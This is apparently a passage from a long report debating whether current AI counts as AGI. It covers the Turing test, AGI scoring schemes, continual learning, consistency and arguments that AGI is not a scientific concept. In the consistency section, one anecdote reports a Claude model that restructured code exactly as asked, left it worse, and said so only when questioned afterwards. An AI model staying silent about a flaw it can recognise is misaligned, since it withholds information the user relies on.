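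Hall agrees that AI can be very useful. She expects it to become part of the teams that decide how to handle a legal case, a medical diagnosis or a struggling pupil, and hopes it might lead to a four-day week. She compared current worries about AI to the alarm when calculators were first used in classrooms, and noted that finance now runs on computers and employs more people than ever. The comparison works better for jobs than for trust, because a language model can give a false answer to a good question, while a calculator is wrong mainly when someone types in the wrong numbers.

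Hall said at an alumni event with Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, that AI was "too profound a breakthrough not to use it", according to the University of Southampton. They also discussed misinformation, deepfakes and AI's harm to the environment. By 2026 her university was preparing an "AI driving licence" for new students and planning an AI module for every degree.

Hall's emphasis has changed somewhat. On Sky News in June 2023, she discussed possible long-term dangers and the nearer problem of disinformation, according to the University of Southampton's *Beth Rigby interviews Dame Wendy Hall on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In the 2025 interview, she stressed that AI could not take control "at the moment". A year later, she described software that acts on its own as inevitable and said there were a few years left to prepare for it. She seems to have kept her doubts about AGI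 even as her concern grew.

### The Turing test at 75

Hall's best-documented argument about machine intelligence concerns the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950 in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. In its familiar form, a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart.

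On 2 October 2025 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and Southampton's Web Science Institute, which Hall directs, marked the paper's 75th anniversary. In *The Grand AGI Delusion*, Marcus credits Hall and the computing pioneer Alan Kay with organising the day. The three panels discussed what Turing had meant, whether his test was still relevant, and what AGI is or will be, according to the Royal Society's *Celebrating the 75th anniversary of the Turing Test* (2025). More than 175 people attended and over 1,000 watched online, according to the University of Southampton's *Web Science Institute celebrates 75 years of the Turing Test* (2025). Kay, Marcus and Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist, gave the main talks, and Marcus argued in his that AGI is not close.

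Hall opened the meeting by saying that Turing "overestimated the intelligence of human beings, because it's incredibly easy to fool people". Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* reports that the speakers broadly agreed and thought the test should be retired. Their main evidence was ELIZA, a chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s. ELIZA looked for key words in what a user typed and returned stock replies like a psychotherapist's. Some users still believed it understood them and asked to be alone with it. Kay, who knew Weizenbaum, said Weizenbaum was shocked that such a simple program produced these delusions in normal people after very short exposure.

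Sarah Dillon, a professor at Cambridge, added that Turing never meant the paper to be treated as so important. It contains seven imitation games, and his student Robin Gandy remembered him writing it quickly and with relish, as a kind of propaganda for computing. She thinks passing the test shows only that a machine can imitate some human intellectual operations.

These criticisms matter because language models can now pass versions of the test, and Chen and colleagues count that as the first level of their evidence. The worry that people are easy to fool goes back to ELIZA, sixty years ago, long before ChatGPT. That counts against the suspicion a defender of AGI might have that the sceptics found fault with the test only once machines began to pass it.

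ELIZA is weaker evidence against the Turing test, because ELIZA failed it. Its users were looking for a sympathetic listener, whereas Turing's judge is trying to identify the machine and has a person to compare it with. ELIZA therefore shows that we should distrust the casual impression that a chatbot understands us. A machine that fooled determined judges and still plainly lacked intelligence would show that the test is too easy. The two sides disagree about whether today's language models are such machines.

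Hall chaired the panel on AGI. Its members generally thought AGI was not a useful goal, according to *75 Years of the Turing Test*, a blog post by malm, who attended. He added that few speakers came from industry and that the panel's only company representative, William Isaac of Google DeepMind, looked rather isolated. The panel's agreement is therefore poor evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. It also doesn't show what Hall herself thought, since she was chairing.

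### Wooldridge and the AI that researchers expected

In her dialogue with Hassabis, Hall mentioned a recent talk by Wooldridge on how AI will change the teaching of computer science. Wooldridge is a professor at Oxford and a founder of the field of multi-agent systems, which studies how AI programs can act for themselves and work with one another. He was also the first computer scientist to win the Royal Society's Michael Faraday Prize for science communication, according to Thinking Digital's *Michael Wooldridge*.

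Wooldridge gave his prize lecture, "This is not the AI we were promised", on 18 February 2026. The longer summary in Stagetext's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026) says that systems like ChatGPT "manifestly fail many of the most basic tests of rational intelligence", cannot tell what is true, and are "hopelessly inconsistent". The Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026) calls these systems remarkable, and says it is easy to conclude that the old dream of intelligent machines has come true because they seem to be confident, articulate experts on anything.

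The lecture contrasted these systems with classical ideas of logic and reason, according to *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026), an announcement from AISB, a British society for AI research. For decades, many researchers expected to build intelligence out of explicit facts and rules. Such a program might store "the cooker is in the kitchen" and "the kitchen is downstairs", and derive that the cooker is downstairs. A programmer can trace every step, and if the stored facts don't settle a question, the program can report that it has no answer. The main weakness is that somebody has to write down the facts, and ordinary life requires an enormous number of them.

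Language models have roughly the opposite strengths. They learn a vast amount from text, but they don't store it as a list of statements that a program can check for contradictions, so they can give opposite answers to two wordings of the same question.

In classical logic, a program that accepts a single contradiction can prove anything. Suppose it accepts both "the door is locked" and "the door is not locked". From the first, it can derive "the door is locked or the moon is made of cheese", since an "or" statement is true whenever one half of it is. The second statement rules out the locked door, so the program can conclude that the moon is made of cheese, and it could prove any other claim the same way.

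People also contradict themselves, without coming to believe that the moon is made of cheese. Wooldridge's comparison shows that today's AI is not what logicians hoped for, but its inconsistency counts against human-level intelligence only if it is worse than ours. Hassabis is more hopeful about AGI, but he also said that current systems are not consistent enough, which gives some support to the idea that they are less consistent than people. The more serious charge is that AI cannot tell what is true, which fits the overconfidence that Quattrociocchi and colleagues found in models.

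### Finding the kitchen

Wooldridge likes to say that AI systems can't even find the kitchen in a house they don't know. The Swedish news site Realtid reported the remark from his May 2026 interview with the Guardian, and took it to mean that models can write essays and imitate human language but lack a basic understanding of the world.

The example is persuasive because almost anyone can find the kitchen in an unfamiliar house. A visitor guesses that it is probably on the ground floor, perhaps towards the back, follows the smell of food or the sound of a fridge, remembers which doors she has already tried, and recognises the room even if she has never seen one like it. But the task mixes two abilities: working out where to look, which takes knowledge of houses and a sense of space, and getting there, which takes a body that can open doors and avoid obstacles.

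Chen and colleagues argue that intelligence doesn't depend on motor skill, so they could dismiss a failure caused by a system's inability to walk. A fairer test would have a person carry a camera around the house and follow the system's directions. If the system still got lost, it would lack an ability that is hard to dismiss as merely physical. If it found the kitchen, the example would be about robots, and would matter only to people who include physical skill in AGI. Realtid reports the example as something Wooldridge says, with no experiment to support it, so it is better as an illustration of what he thinks AI lacks than as evidence that AI lacks it.

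Like Hall, Wooldridge distrusts companies' use of the term AGI, which he thinks is meant to create drama and attract investors. He sees no clear path to AGI and points out that AI has been oversold before. He worries that inflated expectations will hide real progress, and would rather talk about better diagnoses, more efficient energy systems and smarter logistics.

He also describes the race between companies as a prisoner's dilemma: each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if none raced. Hassabis made the same comparison when he told Hall why governments must step in. In March, RNZ (2026) reported Wooldridge's warning that this pressure could cause a major AI disaster and derail the industry. But he largely dismisses the idea of machines taking over, and blames the people who build and finance them. Hall blames some of the same people, but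 takes the machines themselves more seriously as a danger.

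## The case that current systems lack essential human abilities

A single product improvement could make Wooldridge's kitchen example obsolete. Critics make a more durable case when they name an ability that general intelligence requires and explain what in the design of current systems blocks it. In New Delhi, on the day of Wooldridge's prize lecture, Demis Hassabis said current systems lack consistency, continual learning and long-term planning, according to Sharma's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*. Hassabis still expects AGI within years. Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, also say that current systems are weak at handling unfamiliar cases and understanding the physical world, and they think AI needs a different design.

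### Ten abilities and a score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tried to list the necessary abilities systematically. More than thirty people, including Marcus, signed the paper, which defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities.

Their list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built this theory by giving people many different mental tests and working out which scores tend to rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it into ten domains, each worth 10 points, and scored two OpenAI models:

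| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

"Storage" here means keeping new information, such as the name of someone you met yesterday. "Retrieval" means quickly recalling what you already know without making things up. Both models received no marks for avoiding hallucination.

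The scheme specifies kinds of task rather than fixed questions, and anyone can grade a model on them by hand with the best tests available. This makes it harder for a company to train a model for the exact questions, but two graders may disagree. In August 2026 the project's website still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published a full score for a 2026 model. The 57% is therefore a score for a model more than a year old, not for Astra. Google DeepMind has since proposed its own list of abilities in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026).

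Equal weighting has drawn most of the criticism. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strengths make up for a complete failure. Suppose a system scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another. Its ordinary average is 50, but its geometric mean, the square root of 90 × 10, is 30, and its harmonic mean, 2 ÷ (1/90 + 1/10), is 18. A system that scores 50 in both domains gets 50 on all three measures. Fourati averages over a range of means, from the ordinary to the harmonic. Starting from an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5, he gets 24% on this stricter measure, and 7% for GPT-4. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, however good the other nine scores are, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and his result depends partly on the number he chooses.

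In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that the domains differ in importance. He says a slow system can still learn and reason, but one that retains nothing cannot build on experience. He proposes weights that depend partly on how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in people. But his illustrative weights give memory storage only 7% and put more on reasoning, mathematics and reading, where GPT-5 does well. Applied to the scores in the table, they would raise GPT-5's total to about 64%.

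The same ten results can yield a total of 24% or 64%, which makes the total nearly useless as a measure of distance from AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this, warning that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting all ten scores.

### Continual learning

The zero for storage concerns continual learning, which means gaining lasting knowledge and skills from experience after training has ended. An employee whose manager corrects her on Monday does better on Tuesday, and after a year she knows a great deal about the job that nobody wrote down. Hassabis complains that developers train a model and then "freeze" it. One practical reason is that a company tests one version and then runs copies of it for millions of people, and a copy that kept changing would no longer be the version it had tested.

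A further technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys old abilities. The same weights in a network contribute to many answers, so an adjustment that improves one answer can spoil others. The damage grows the further an update moves the model, according to research summarised in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026).

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which updating a model by a common method, with large adjustments at each step, raised its error measure on Wikipedia text from about 12 to about 21,000. Its recall score was zero. The Wikipedia figure hardly moved when the adjustments were the same size but every weight was kept within limits set beforehand. The experimenters ran each setting only once, and they also found a case where a model stayed within the limits and still broke.

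Another experiment traces much of the forgetting to words that the new material leaves out. Training raises the probability of the right next token at the expense of all the others. If engineers retrain a model on Korean text, for example, they repeatedly lower the probability of English words and never raise it again. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports that a one-line change to the training procedure removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in models with up to 12 billion weights. This suggests that engineers can make progress on forgetting, but it doesn't show that they can reduce it enough for a model that must learn every day for years.

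The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that a University of Illinois team and colleagues gave a model graded answers to maths problems and let it change its own weights. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session started from the original weights, so the model never built one improvement on another, which continual learning requires. The Rio Times found no independent replication.

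Meanwhile developers get round the problem in three ways: long contexts, stored notes and retraining.

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. Engineers can put the record of earlier work there, and the model can use it about as well as any other text. But the computation required rises steeply with the length of the text, and the model loses access to whatever no longer fits. Hendrycks and colleagues think this approach fails for jobs that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Hassabis told Big Technology that he wants more efficient context windows that would not store everything.

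With stored notes, the harness saves lessons in a file and gives the model the relevant ones later. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested this with two frozen models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, using software that turned feedback into written rules after each task. The models' success rates rose over repeated trials with the notes and stayed flat without them. The experimenters work for The Memory Company and have an interest in this result, but it is hardly surprising, because people also do better with good notes. However, some skill can't be written down. A bank clerk who has handled thousands of cheques may spot a forged signature without being able to say how, so her successor can't learn the skill from her notes.

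Retraining does change a model's weights, but only occasionally and in large batches. Researchers at Georgia Tech tested it on invented events, such as Brazil winning the 2034 World Cup, which no model could have read about. According to Inc. Russia, one model, Gemma 3, scored 79% on questions about these events with their method, against 54% with an alternative. For exact figures, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane, looking them up in a database still worked better. Retraining can keep a model's general knowledge up to date, but it does little for a user who has just corrected the model.

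*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tests how much these methods achieve together. Each of its six domains contains a hidden pattern that a model can't know from its training, so a model's results improve only if it learns from the earlier tasks. On the July leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, the top system of twelve was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the earlier tasks left in its context. The same model inside Claude Code, a much more elaborate harness, had the same average gain, scored slightly lower overall and cost more. So current systems do learn something from experience, but elaborate software was not yet helping them learn more. These results predate Astra. Two newer benchmarks, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) and *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), extend such testing to professional tasks and to machine-learning research.

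Some critics deny that long contexts and search should count as workarounds. Hendrycks and colleagues tested storage without external tools, and they call long contexts and search "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to hide a weakness. *A bad definition of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions why written reasoning is then allowed. A model that writes out its steps before answering is using its strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic, and GPT-5 got credit for doing so. This is a good objection, since people also use notebooks and aren't marked down for it.

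A fairer approach is to test the whole system, including its notes, over the length of time that matters. Reynolds proposes a similar test: teaching the system something, closing the session, waiting, and testing it again. He would remove the outside supports, but the test could be run both with and without them. With them, a system that has good notes would probably score well above zero. However, none of the experiments above shows a system growing into a job over months as an employee does. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) reports that Mark Girolami, a Cambridge professor who has co-founded a company to sell a remedy, considers this mainly a matter of how developers design and deploy AI, and not necessarily a limit of the architecture. He may well be right, but customers would notice the gap whatever its cause.

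### Consistency

Hassabis's other main complaint is that today's systems can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad yet get elementary maths wrong when the question is worded in a certain way. Human experts, he says, don't usually fail at easier versions of problems in their own field. He adds, in an interview transcribed in Versolexis' *The Future of Intelligence*, that the models still can't play a decent game of chess.

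One likely reason for the difference is the order of learning. A student can't reach olympiad problems without first mastering arithmetic, so success on a hard problem is good evidence that she can do the easy ones. Training rewards a model for solving whatever is in a huge mixture of problems, and that mixture may not include an easy, oddly worded version of a hard problem.

The LessWrong post describes an example from October 2025 in which its writer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to restructure some code. The model followed the instructions exactly but left the code more confusing than before. When asked afterwards whether the change had been a good idea, it answered no. The writer compares it to a hairdresser who gives you the haircut you asked for and then tells you it looks awful. The model could evidently recognise the problem, but did so only when asked.

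OpenAI's Greg Brockman acknowledged this unevenness some months before he declared AGI, calling the technology "very jagged", superhuman at many tasks and poor at some very basic ones, according to R&D World. He expected AGI itself to be jagged but good enough, even at its weakest, for almost any intellectual task on a computer. Hassabis says a truly general system shouldn't be jagged in this way. The two men describe current systems in much the same terms but disagree about how uneven a system can be and still count as general.

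The best reply to Hassabis is that some of these failures have little to do with reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, discuss Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test in which one works out the missing piece of a visual pattern. Top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got the problems as text descriptions than when they got the pictures, and with text they beat most people. Similarly, enlarging a visual puzzle without changing its logic made models much worse at it. This suggests that the models had trouble seeing the puzzle. It is still a failure, since a person would hardly notice the enlargement, but better vision might cure it. (Adam Khoja is one of the people who signed *A Definition of AGI*, so he is not a neutral judge of its implications.)

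Wording can sway human experts too. Doctors tend to favour an operation more when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die. To show that models are worse, someone would have to give experts and models the same pairs of hard and easy problems, in several wordings, and count the failures on the easy ones. Hassabis offers examples but no such count. His point is still plausible, and if success on hard problems doesn't guarantee success on easy ones, users have to check the easy ones too.

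### Cases unlike the training data

Marcus thinks such failures have a common cause. R&D World reports that in his talk at the Royal Society he said these systems often struggle with material unlike what they were trained on, a problem he had written about in 1998. His examples included models that can't label the parts of an elephant, draw five hands when asked for three, and produce wiring diagrams that "might actually kill people".

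Suppose a simple network is trained to copy binary numbers, but all its training examples are even, so they all end in 0. The part of the network that produces the last digit learns to always produce 0, which is correct for every example. When the network is then given 111 (seven), it answers 110 (six). A child who had seen the same examples would probably understand that the task is to copy, and answer correctly. Marcus worries that language models also learn wrong procedures that fit their training examples, on an enormous scale, and that we fail to notice because so few of our questions fall outside what they have seen.

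Today's models don't fail at this task. The induction heads discussed earlier copy sequences that were not in a model's training data, so at least some of what the model learns is a general procedure. The elephant example is also weaker evidence than it looks. It closely resembles Gary Smith's possum example, and the errors may come from how developers connected the drawing system to the language model.

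A more general reply is that hardly anything falls outside the training data once they include most of what people have written, plus millions of practice problems. This would satisfy an employer with routine work, but not François Chollet, the creator of the ARC tests, because he defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Marcus says he has heard for 25 years that a little more data would solve the problem.

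He also argues that scaling, or improving models by adding data and computing power, is an observed trend that can stop, as Moore's law did for computer chips. He thought GPT-5 "just okay" and took it as a sign that the trend was fading. In the paper he signed that same month, GPT-5 scores more than twice as high as GPT-4. The two judgements are compatible, because a model can improve greatly on familiar kinds of task and stay brittle on unfamiliar ones. So neither a disappointing release nor an impressive one is good evidence about his argument, which has to be tested on problems that are really new.

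### Models of the physical world

LeCun's central argument is that text leaves out much of what people know about the physical world. Babies watch and handle objects, and so learn that they fall, that they still exist behind a curtain, and that a full cup needs more care than an empty one. People seldom write this down because readers already know it. A system that learns mainly from text therefore gets a thin, second-hand account of the physical world and, he argues, cannot reliably predict the results of an action and plan accordingly. LeCun wants AI to learn largely from video, by predicting what will happen next in a simplified representation of the scene rather than every pixel.

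Tests with pictures and video have answers that aren't in any book, unlike Chen and colleagues' question about a candle under a jar. In IntPhys 2, a benchmark from Meta, a model watches short videos and judges whether the events are physically plausible. Khoja and Hiscott report that in October 2025 the best models did only slightly better than chance. This is strong evidence for LeCun's view, at least about the models of that time, because the task requires neither expertise nor the ability to handle objects.

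Scores on other visual tests were rising quickly. On part of SPACE, which tests spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% a year later, while people average 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests whether a model can keep track of where things are as the viewpoint changes, the same two models scored 38.8% and 59.7%. These results are relevant to Wooldridge's kitchen example, since one of the sample questions Hendrycks and colleagues give is whether the refrigerator is on your left or right when you face the kitchen window. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close the gap and would not be surprised by large gains on IntPhys 2 too. LeCun thinks more fundamental advances may be needed. The spatial scores somewhat support Khoja and Hiscott, but improvement at answering questions about a room does not establish that a model can predict what will happen in it.

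### Do errors compound?

LeCun has another argument, which applies to any system that produces its output one token at a time. Suppose each step has a chance *e* of being wrong, the steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the whole answer. The chance that an answer of *n* steps is entirely right is then

(1 − *e*)^*n*

With *e* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, this is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. A system that is right 99% of the time at each step would therefore fail on nearly two thirds of 100-step tasks, and it would succeed on 500-step tasks less than 1% of the time. If language models worked this way, they could never do long tasks, however well they did short ones. This would also explain the weakness in long-term planning that Hassabis describes.

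The arithmetic is right, but it rests on doubtful assumptions, including that every error is fatal. There are many good ways to write a sentence or a program, so an odd choice of word seldom ruins the result, and a model can notice a real mistake and go back. Reinforcement learning encourages this, because attempts that recover from a mistake earn the same reward as attempts that never made one. If the system catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the chance of a lasting error at each step drops from 0.01 to 0.001, and the chance of getting through a hundred steps without one rises from 37% to about 90%.

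The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. If a model misunderstands the task in one run out of a hundred and gets every step of that run wrong, but makes no errors in the other ninety-nine, the average error rate is still 1% per step, yet 99% of the runs succeed. Dependence between errors can also make results worse, since a model may base the rest of its work on one false assumption.

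Error correction works only if the system can tell that something has gone wrong. A coding agent can run its code and read the error message. An agent that drafts a market analysis gets no such signal, and the overconfidence that Quattrociocchi and colleagues found suggests that it may not notice its own mistakes. LeCun's formula therefore doesn't prove that language models can't do long tasks, but it does show that long tasks depend on a low rate of *uncorrected* errors. It also shows how much small improvements can matter. At an error rate of 1% per step, a system has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 0.1% that rises to 693 steps.

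### Whether a body is required

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and movement because they want to measure only the mind. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that they dropped six physical or sensory domains from the classification of human abilities they started with.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same theory of intelligence but makes the opposite choice. It defines generality as the average of two equally weighted parts, the average cognitive score and the sensorimotor score, so a system that was perfect at everything except using a body would get 50%. The paper justifies this with psychological evidence that the body is central to human thought, but evidence about how people come to think doesn't settle what a thinker must be able to do. By this formula, Stephen Hawking, whom Chen and colleagues use as an example,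 would have lost up to half of his generality to his illness.

A better reason to care about robots is that much human work is physical. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. This division seems right, because physical ability matters to whether AI could take over the economy but not to whether it can reason like a human. In February, Hassabis expected major advances in robotics within two to three years but thought wide deployment would need more research.

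Researchers can test an AI system's physical understanding without requiring it to have a body. For example, one sample task in *A Definition of AGI* is to pick the path a zip should follow to close a suitcase.

### One more breakthrough or a different design

Everyone in this part of the dispute agrees that the gaps existed in late 2025, but they disagree about what it would take to close them. Hassabis thinks one or two breakthroughs may still be needed, and his candidates include continual learning and better memory. Khoja and Hiscott are even more optimistic. They expect routine research to solve the problems with vision, hearing, speed and hallucination. On hallucination, they note that GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, while Anthropic's Claude models gave far fewer. If one company has already reduced a fault, it probably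 isn't built into the technology. They think only continual learning needs a breakthrough, about as big as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024.

Marcus thinks the whole approach is mistaken. He told the Royal Society that the mind has parts that work in different ways, and that predicting sequences is just one of the things it does. He wants modular systems that combine several methods. The AI he admires most is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. He doubts that AGI is the right goal at present.

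The two camps may disagree less than they seem to. Astra in its harness already combines a language model with a file of notes, a web browser and a computer that runs its programs. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that long-term memory might be an added module that continually adjusts the model's weights. If that worked, Khoja could call it the expected breakthrough and Marcus the hybrid design he had been asking for.

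If LeCun is right, systems built around language models should keep doing badly at judging whether a video is physically possible, even as their other scores rise, whereas Khoja and Hiscott's view implies that this score should rise too. Anyone with access to Astra could test this by running IntPhys 2 again and comparing the result with chance.

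## The case that AGI is not a scientific concept

LeCun thinks current AI is far from human intelligence, and he also objects to the term AGI. Several other researchers go further and say that "How close is AI to human level?" is the wrong question. Some think AGI is a bad research goal or a sales pitch. Others deny that human intelligence is general, or that anyone can rank people and machines on one scale.

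### Six problems with AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, presented their case at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The sixteen authors work at universities, non-profits and companies, including Google. They say that talk of AGI makes six problems worse:

- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word and wrongly assume that they share a goal.
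- Bad science: vague concepts lead to experiments that could never prove a claim wrong.
- Presumed neutrality: researchers present a goal as purely technical when it depends on political or ethical choices.
- Goal lottery: a field adopts a goal because of luck or incentives, whatever its merits.
- Generality debt: developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
- Exclusion: the people whom AI affects, and experts in other subjects, get little say in its goals.

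The problem of bad science matters most to the dispute about Astra. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention researchers who built a model that could link objects to their wider visual context and took this as evidence of "imagination", a word that suggests far more than the experiment measured. The term "general intelligence" can mislead in the same way. If nobody says beforehand which results would count against AGI, a company can present almost any good result as evidence for it. The goalpost charge also becomes hard to settle, because nobody can show that a standard has moved unless someone fixed it in advance.

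The word "general" is no clearer than "intelligence". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings that researchers have given it, including the ability to perform many tasks and the capacity to learn any task. Something can meet one of these two definitions and not the other. A newborn baby can learn thousands of skills but has hardly any, while a language model with fixed weights has many skills but doesn't retain anything new it learns.

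Their main example of the goal lottery is the race for top benchmark scores, which brings publicity and money even when the scores are a poor guide to practical use. They doubted whether even the ARC tests did more good than harm, given the media attention. Brockman's post about ARC-AGI-3 a year later is the kind of publicity they feared. They also recall that AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, for reasons that proved mistaken, while industry invested in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules.

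They recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many goals by different methods, and let more communities and disciplines help choose the goals. If the field must have a single goal, they propose benefiting people. That goal sounds at least as vague as AGI, but they reply that there are established ways to find out whether a technology meets the needs of, say, patients.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they can't rule out a better definition of AGI. But they argue that people want AGI as a goal largely because it would unify the field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word will feed hype however carefully researchers define it. These are good reasons to choose other goals, but they don't show that "Astra is AGI" is meaningless. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also don't claim that every disputed concept is useless. They cite research which holds that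 disagreement about the concept of privacy is healthy because it lets the concept adapt to new technology.

### Motive and meaning

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender are harsher. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they call the term a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They say it helps technology executives avoid accountability while collecting billions in private and public money. They quote the investor Masayoshi Son, who promised at the launch of Stargate, an American programme to build AI infrastructure, that AGI was coming "very, very soon". In their view, such promises encouraged the US House of Representatives to pass a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI.

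Hanna and Bender claim both that people use the term AGI for gain and that it has no precise definition. Either could be true without the other. Oil companies, for example, quote their "proven reserves" to attract investors, and that term has a strict definition. Hanna and Bender supply another example when they describe the agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profit as "much more well-defined" than the usual definitions. An accountant could apply that test, but it measures profit, which is a poor guide to intelligence.

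Motive still matters, because a company that leaves AGI undefined can claim to have achieved it whenever that is most useful. But a sceptic can exploit the same vagueness to avoid ever conceding that it has been achieved.

### Is human intelligence general?

In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argues that evolution specialised human intelligence for survival, and that we seem general to ourselves only because we can't see our blind spots. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with Manyika, he points out that a $30 gadget can beat most of us at chess. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, says that even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered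 the greatest player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

LeCun also relies on the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which, roughly, no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. For example, if a sequence of four binary digits begins 0, 0, 0, the last digit could be 0 or 1. If all sequences are equally likely, a learner who expects the pattern to continue will be right half the time, and so will one who expects it to break. A method can do better than chance only in a world with the kind of patterns it is suited to, so every successful learner is specialised to some extent.

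Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise somewhat, but said the brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He found it amazing that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A simple calculation supports this. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of 60 yes-or-no inputs has to cover 2^60 combinations, or about 1.15 × 10^18. If the rule has no pattern, the only way to learn it is to store every answer, which would take about 144,000 terabytes. Nearly all such rules have no pattern, so no person could learn them.

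This shows that people are not universal learners, but hardly anyone wants a machine to learn patternless rules. In ordinary use, "general" rarely means "universal". A general hospital, for example, treats many kinds of patient but not every disease. Hassabis's standard for AGI, all the cognitive capabilities humans have, still makes sense even if "general" is too grand a name for it.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that what a field calls its goal affects its research, so the dispute is not only about a word. They say researchers who think people are general will imitate people and neglect useful tasks that people can't do. They want the field to aim instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at any human task and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills.

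The paper's proposed replacement has some of the same faults. It leaves "useful" undefined. The paper also criticises OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to most economically valuable work, because testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks. But testing whether a system could learn to exceed people at *any* human task would present the same difficulty.

### One scale or many

Neil Lawrence, the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at Cambridge, objects to ranking intelligence at all. In Koetsier's interview *AGI*, he compares AGI to an "artificial general vehicle" and asks whether that would be a bicycle, a pickup truck or a spy plane. The answer depends on whether you want to get fit on the way to work or photograph the Soviet Union. A van that carries more is also heavier and slower, and Lawrence sees similar trade-offs in intelligence. A planner does better than an improviser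 when a task goes as expected, but worse when it doesn't.

Lawrence also thinks that people and machines differ too much for the comparison to make sense. In *The Atomic Human*, the slides for a talk, Lawrence (2025) estimates that a person communicates about 2,000 bits of information a minute and a computer about 600 billion. The computer is 300 million times faster, roughly the ratio of the speed of light to walking pace. Because people can tell each other so little, they have become good at guessing what others think, and they rely on a shared culture for the rest. He was still using these figures in a talk in July 2026 (Lawrence, 2026). In *The artificial key to a better tomorrow*, Çıtak (2024) reports that Lawrence considers it "absurd" to treat machine intelligence as if it were on a path to becoming like ours.

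People and computers communicate at different speeds, but their results can still be compared. The vehicle analogy is more instructive, because no single number ranks a bicycle against a truck. But a claim to have *matched* human ability doesn't need such a number. A system that did as well as a person on each of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list would be at human level on that list, however the scores were combined. A claim to be *close* to human level does depend on how they are combined, which is why GPT-5's total could come out at 24% or 64%. Lawrence's objection is therefore weak against a strict definition of AGI, but strong against statements such as "we are 57% of the way there".

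Lawrence traces the idea of a single scale to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who he says was supporting Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics. This history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't settle whether the measurements are any good. *The limits of machine intelligence* (*EMBO Reports*, 2019) says that eugenicists used early intelligence tests to oppress minorities, and that employers, teachers and psychologists still use such tests to assess people.

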